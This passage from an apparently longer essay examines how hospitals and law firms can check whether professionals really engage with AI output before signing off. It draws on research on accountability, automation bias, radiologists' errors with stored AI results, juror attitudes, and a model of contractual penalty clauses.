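In both cases, the lawyers' accounts were most informative where the judge could compare them with a document. Both hearings took place only because someone had found errors in the briefs.

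### What questioning can miss

Twenty minutes of questions about each of 100 scans would take more than 33 hours. A hospital would have time to ask about perhaps one scan in a hundred, chosen at random. It would learn about its department, as in an audit, but it would have asked nothing about the other 99 patients. Questioning every decision makes sense only where decisions are rare and serious, such as whether to perform a dangerous operation.

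The timing of the questions affects the value of the answers. People who describe their thinking only after finishing a task forget some of it and invent some of it. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans since March may not remember one from that month. She can look at it again and give excellent reasons for her report, but those reasons will come from the second reading. Advance notice creates a different problem, because someone who signed without looking can use a week to study the file or have a chatbot predict the questions.

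Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of signers had engaged with their cases, and that an examiner asks each of them about a changed case:

| When the examiner asks | Engaged signers who pass | Unengaged signers who pass | Share engaged among those who pass | Share engaged among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, without notice | 85% | 15% | 93% | 29% |
| After a week's notice | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
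| Six months later, without notice | 50% | 15% | 89% | 58% |

Advance notice mostly makes a pass weaker evidence of engagement, because signers who didn't engage with the case have had time to prepare. Waiting longer to question signers mostly makes a failure less informative, since more than half of those who fail after six months did engage with the case at the time. A hospital that disciplined everyone who failed then would mostly be punishing people for forgetting.

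Some people are also better at talking than others. An experienced radiologist may recognise a blockage at a glance but struggle to say how, particularly in her second language, while a confident colleague may talk his way around a question he can't answer. Examiners can reduce this advantage by asking for actions, such as marking where the vessel stops or sorting five new scans into blocked and open. A judge's work offers fewer such tasks because so much of it is arguing in words.

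These questions also cannot establish when the understanding began, because someone can acquire the abilities Hills describes after signing. If a radiologist approves a flag at 08:14, hears at noon that the family has complained, and then studies the scan for an hour, she may pass every test at one o'clock. She may also work out the answer for the first time while the examiner is speaking. A locked first judgement or a note from that morning could show that she had the reasons earlier.

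An examiner can avoid this problem by asking before the decision takes effect. If an official has to answer two questions about a claimant's letter before a benefit refusal goes out, it doesn't matter if he understood the letter only when asked, because he can still change the refusal. In stroke care, where a few minutes can matter, the questions would usually have to wait until after treatment.

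## Does checking the process make professionals think more carefully?

A radiologist who knows that a colleague may question her about a scan has a reason to study it properly before she signs the report. If she does, the check improves her decision as well as providing evidence about it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability". Their experiments suggest that it makes some people think harder, has no effect on others, and leads some to look for the answer that will please whoever is asking.

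### The audience and the timing

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

- has views they don't know;
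- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they decided, and not about getting a particular result;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

A professional who knows her reviewer's views can agree with them, which is easier than thinking the case through. For example, a radiologist who knows that the head of her department trusts the software can prepare for his questions by accepting its flags. If she doesn't know his view, she has to consider objections to either answer, and she may notice a problem with her own. It also matters whether she learns that she will be questioned before she decides, because people who have already committed to an answer tend to put their effort into defending it.

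In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He added that people need to respect the audience.

Many hospital checks would not meet these conditions. An audit that staff first hear about months after signing their reports cannot affect how they read the scans, although it can encourage them to defend what they wrote. A department can improve the timing by announcing random questioning in advance, but the questioner would also have to keep her opinion of the software to herself.

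### Process and outcome accountability

In experiments published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability, or having to justify how you reach a judgement, with outcome accountability, or having to answer for the result. People who had to justify their process gave better-calibrated probability judgements. When a well-calibrated doctor says she is 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time.

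Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe similar results from other laboratories, where process accountability led people to search for more information and made them less likely to keep putting money into failing investments. One explanation is that answering only for results is more stressful, because people can do everything right and still be blamed, without the protection that a defensible method gives those who answer for their process. Outcome accountability also requires people to be accurate without showing them how.

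Outcome accountability does better on some tasks. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which it improved people's judgement of a pattern as a whole but worsened their performance on simpler tasks that called for analysis. An experienced radiologist who recognises a blockage at a glance may be doing something closer to the first kind of task, so asking her for step-by-step reasons might not help.

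The laboratory results may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. Patil and colleagues point out that participants usually did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to find one that almost anybody would accept. But hospitals and law firms normally tell staff which procedure to follow. If a checklist requires the sentence "AI output reviewed and clinically correlated", a doctor can satisfy her evaluator just by writing it.

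The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. They often offered people under process accountability an interview about their thinking, which suggests respect, while some people under outcome accountability just received a bonus for good results. Small changes of wording could have a similar effect, such as replacing the invitation "we ask that you explain" your conclusion with "you will be required to explain" it, which is closer to a threat.

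Process accountability does not always work. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports no improvement in either.

### Experiments on automation bias

None of this research shows directly whether accountability helps people resist a machine's wrong advice. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began studying this with simulated flights. In the kind of task they used, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right.

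The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (88.67 compared with 83.68).

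In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. They told different groups of students that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their tracking, while a comparison group had to justify nothing. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, both when the aid missed events and when it gave bad instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce the bias. A hospital that mainly asks its radiologists about turnaround times therefore has little reason to expect those questions to help them catch more of the software's mistakes.

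A later experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

Accountability has had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students and commercial pilots.

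Feeling accountable may have made those pilots check, or pilots who check everything may also tend to feel accountable. The difference between students and pilots is easier to explain. A student in a laboratory is accountable to nobody until an experimenter asks for reasons, but a pilot already answers to her airline, her passengers and the regulator, so one more person asking changes little. The same could be true of a radiologist, who knows that a missed bleed can lead to a lawsuit.

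These experiments also used aids that issued short alerts. A student could compare an alert with a gauge in a second or two, whereas a doctor may need several minutes to check a page of fluent diagnosis from a chatbot. Accountability may make her want to check the page, but it doesn't make checking quicker. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins used a more recent kind of system, an AI agent that managed resources alongside a person. Half of their 40 participants expected to have to justify their strategy. But the researchers measured how much people shared with the agent, and someone can cooperate well with an AI system without questioning it.

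### When the AI's output stays on file

A hospital that wants to check its radiologists' work later has to keep the AI's output. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment to test whether keeping that output changes how radiologists read images (*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*).

Six radiologists each looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, usually several months apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session, the radiologists had no AI results. In the other three, they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" beside each image, supposedly from a different AI program each time. The researchers had chosen these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI's results from two of these sessions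 and delete the results from the other. In one of the two "keep" sessions, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "Abnormal".

The researchers left out one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. On the 12 X-rays where the AI was wrong, the other five made these errors:

| Session | Cancers missed (AI wrongly said "Normal") | Needless follow-up (AI wrongly said "Abnormal") |
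|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists were somewhat more likely to go along with a wrong AI result when they thought it would be kept in the patient's file than when they thought it would be deleted. This effect was far smaller than the harm done by the wrong results themselves. The difference between "kept" and "deleted" was statistically significant for needless follow-up (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13).

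This is weak evidence. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 readings, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over an experiment, which may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a hospital. The box looks more promising, since missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with it (p = 0.04). But the session with the box always came last, so practice may have helped.

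Bernstein and colleagues had also told the radiologists that a senior colleague would compare their performance with the others'. This was untrue, but it made them accountable to an expert in every session. They still missed about ten times as many cancers when the AI wrongly gave the result "Normal". The experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without that pressure.

### How jurors treat a radiologist who overrides the AI

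Radiologists have some reason to worry about a stored AI result. In a 2025 NEJM AI study, also led by Bernstein, 1,334 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. In the other, he missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether AI had helped the radiologist, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

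Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives the results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but he lost the support of about a quarter of the jurors when he disagreed with an AI that was right, compared with when the AI made the mistake too.

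A radiologist who doubts an AI's flag for a brain bleed is therefore legally safer accepting it, since a patient who has an unneeded scan is much less likely to sue than one whose bleed she missed. She also has a reason to accept a "Normal" result that she slightly doubts, because she knows that a jury will probably be kinder to her if the AI missed the problem too.

In Lerner and Tetlock's terms, the stored output removes the radiologist's uncertainty about her audience's views. She doesn't know who will read the file, but she can guess that this person will ask why she ignored the AI. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that company managers may also follow an algorithm when they have to report to someone, because they expect that person to value its advice. A log that a hospital keeps as evidence that radiologists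 think independently could therefore make them less likely to do so.

Deleting the output would remove this pressure, but it would also destroy the evidence an inspector needs to tell whether the radiologist copied the AI. A hospital could instead store the software's error rates next to each result. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI when they know the software isn't perfect. The hospital could also examine a sample of the cases in which radiologists agreed with the AI, because agreeing remains the safe choice as long as only overrides are questioned.

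### The case against process checks

Some critics doubt that better-designed checks would solve the problem. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described the spread of auditing through British public life in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, so they inspect the systems that are supposed to control it. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. Sometimes these records have little connection with the real work. In other cases auditing comes to dominate the work, as when doctors start to treat the things auditors measure as the purpose of their job. In Power's account, an audit can reassure the public in either case, because hardly anyone asks for evidence that the audit works.

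In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they require people to do things that, on the available evidence, people cannot do, such as reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend using a faulty algorithm it could not otherwise justify by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The company that sold the algorithm can use the same defense.

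The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish asked what happens to that official when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame for an accident and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to automation doing most of the flying, lost control of the plane. The public focused more on their errors than on a design that had left them out of practice and then suddenly put them in charge.

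Together, these arguments describe a hospital that buys mediocre software and names a radiologist as the safeguard. It gives her forty seconds per scan, keeps her signatures as proof that the safeguard works, and blames her when a patient dies. More checks on her could make this worse, because a detailed log of her clicks would give the hospital's lawyers more to use against her without recording who set the forty-second limit.

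The criticism holds for any check that examines only the person at the end of the process, but it is less convincing against checks that test whether people can do the job under the conditions they are given. Green himself wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it as proposed. Planted errors can provide that evidence. If thirty careful radiologists miss most of the planted false flags at forty seconds per scan, the hospital has learned that its schedule is unsafe, and it has no good reason to discipline any of them.

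### A model of penalty clauses

Another way to shift the burden to the institution is to make it pay when AI-assisted work fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models mathematically how contracts could do this. The penalties are sums that a company promises its client, not punishments for individual reviewers.

Suppose a company reads scans for hospitals and claims to employ radiologists who can overrule its software. The hospitals can't see whether this is true, and training certificates prove little. But a company with capable radiologists will fail less often, so it can afford to promise a large payment for each failure, while a company without them can't. Hospitals can then tell which company they are dealing with from the size of the promised payment.

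The company has to promise more than the loss, because clients can't prove every failure. Suppose a failure costs £100,000 and clients could normally prove 85% of failures. Suppose also that the checker and the software rely on the same underlying AI model, so they share many errors, which reduces the chance of proof by 40%. Clients can then prove only 0.85 × 0.6, or 51%, of failures. To make up for the other 49%, the company has to promise about £196,000.

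Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. US courts generally limit these clauses to a reasonable estimate of the loss. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts can enforce a larger sum if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that a court would accept maintaining human expertise as a legitimate interest, but only in markets where these promises distinguish good companies from bad ones. The promises can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them, so each condition depends on the other.

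Let m be the multiple of the loss that companies and clients expect courts to enforce, and F(m) the share of cases in which a promise worth that much would be large enough to work. With Bauer's figures for England, the expected multiple in the next period is

1 + 3 × F(m)

If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, the promise works in about 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38 and eventually to 4. If they expect 1.6 times the loss, the promise works in only about 8% of cases, and the expected multiple drops to about 1.23 and eventually to 1, where no company can use a promise to show that its reviewers are capable. The tipping point is an expected multiple of 1.77, or between about 1.6 and 2.2 under Bauer's alternative assumptions.

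A shortage of money can push the market past this point. If insurers withdraw cover and companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, the expected multiple falls below 1.77 and keeps falling after the cover returns. In the model, companies can limit the damage by writing the promise in a form that courts don't review as a penalty, such as a price adjustment.

Bauer's model includes whether a company maintains capable reviewers, but not how much attention a radiologist pays or whether they decide to read a particular scan. Its central legal assumption is untested, since Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human expertise behind AI-assisted work as an interest of this kind. He chose the numbers to fit legal sources and earlier calculations rather than estimating them from contracts. He discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

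Still, in the model, process records are useful even if they can't show what a professional was thinking. If logs made failures 10% easier to prove, the tipping point would fall from 1.77 to 1.54, and promises to pay would be easier to sustain. A company with its own money at stake would then have a reason to give its radiologists more than forty seconds.

### What the checks cost patients and clients

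Proving that she thought about one patient leaves a doctor less time for others. Doctors already spend much of their day on records. Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 US physicians for 430 hours and reported in 2016 that the physicians spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a department reads 100 flagged scans a day, the software is wrong about five of them, and the radiologists catch three of the five errors. The department then requires two minutes of written reasons for every scan, and the radiologists catch an average of 3.5 errors a day. The writing takes 200 minutes a day, or 400 minutes for each additional error caught. That might be worthwhile for brain bleeds, but it would not be if the errors rarely harmed anyone and the same time would have allowed ten unhurried conversations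 with patients.

The department could instead pick five scans at random each day, after the radiologists have signed, and have a colleague question the radiologist about each one for five minutes. With two people in each conversation, that takes 50 minutes of staff time. The conversations would do more good per minute than the written reasons if they achieved more than a quarter of the benefit. They might well, because the radiologists would know in advance that anyone could ask about any scan, and they could not prepare a stock sentence. If the colleague kept her opinion of the software to herself, the conversations would also meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, although the radiologists might still dismiss a colleague they don't respect.

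Law firms face the same choice. A lawyer who writes a memo about how she verified a chatbot's research may bill the client for an hour that adds nothing to the case. If she instead opens each cited decision and saves a copy with the relevant passage marked, she has done the check the client needs, and the record takes only a few more seconds.
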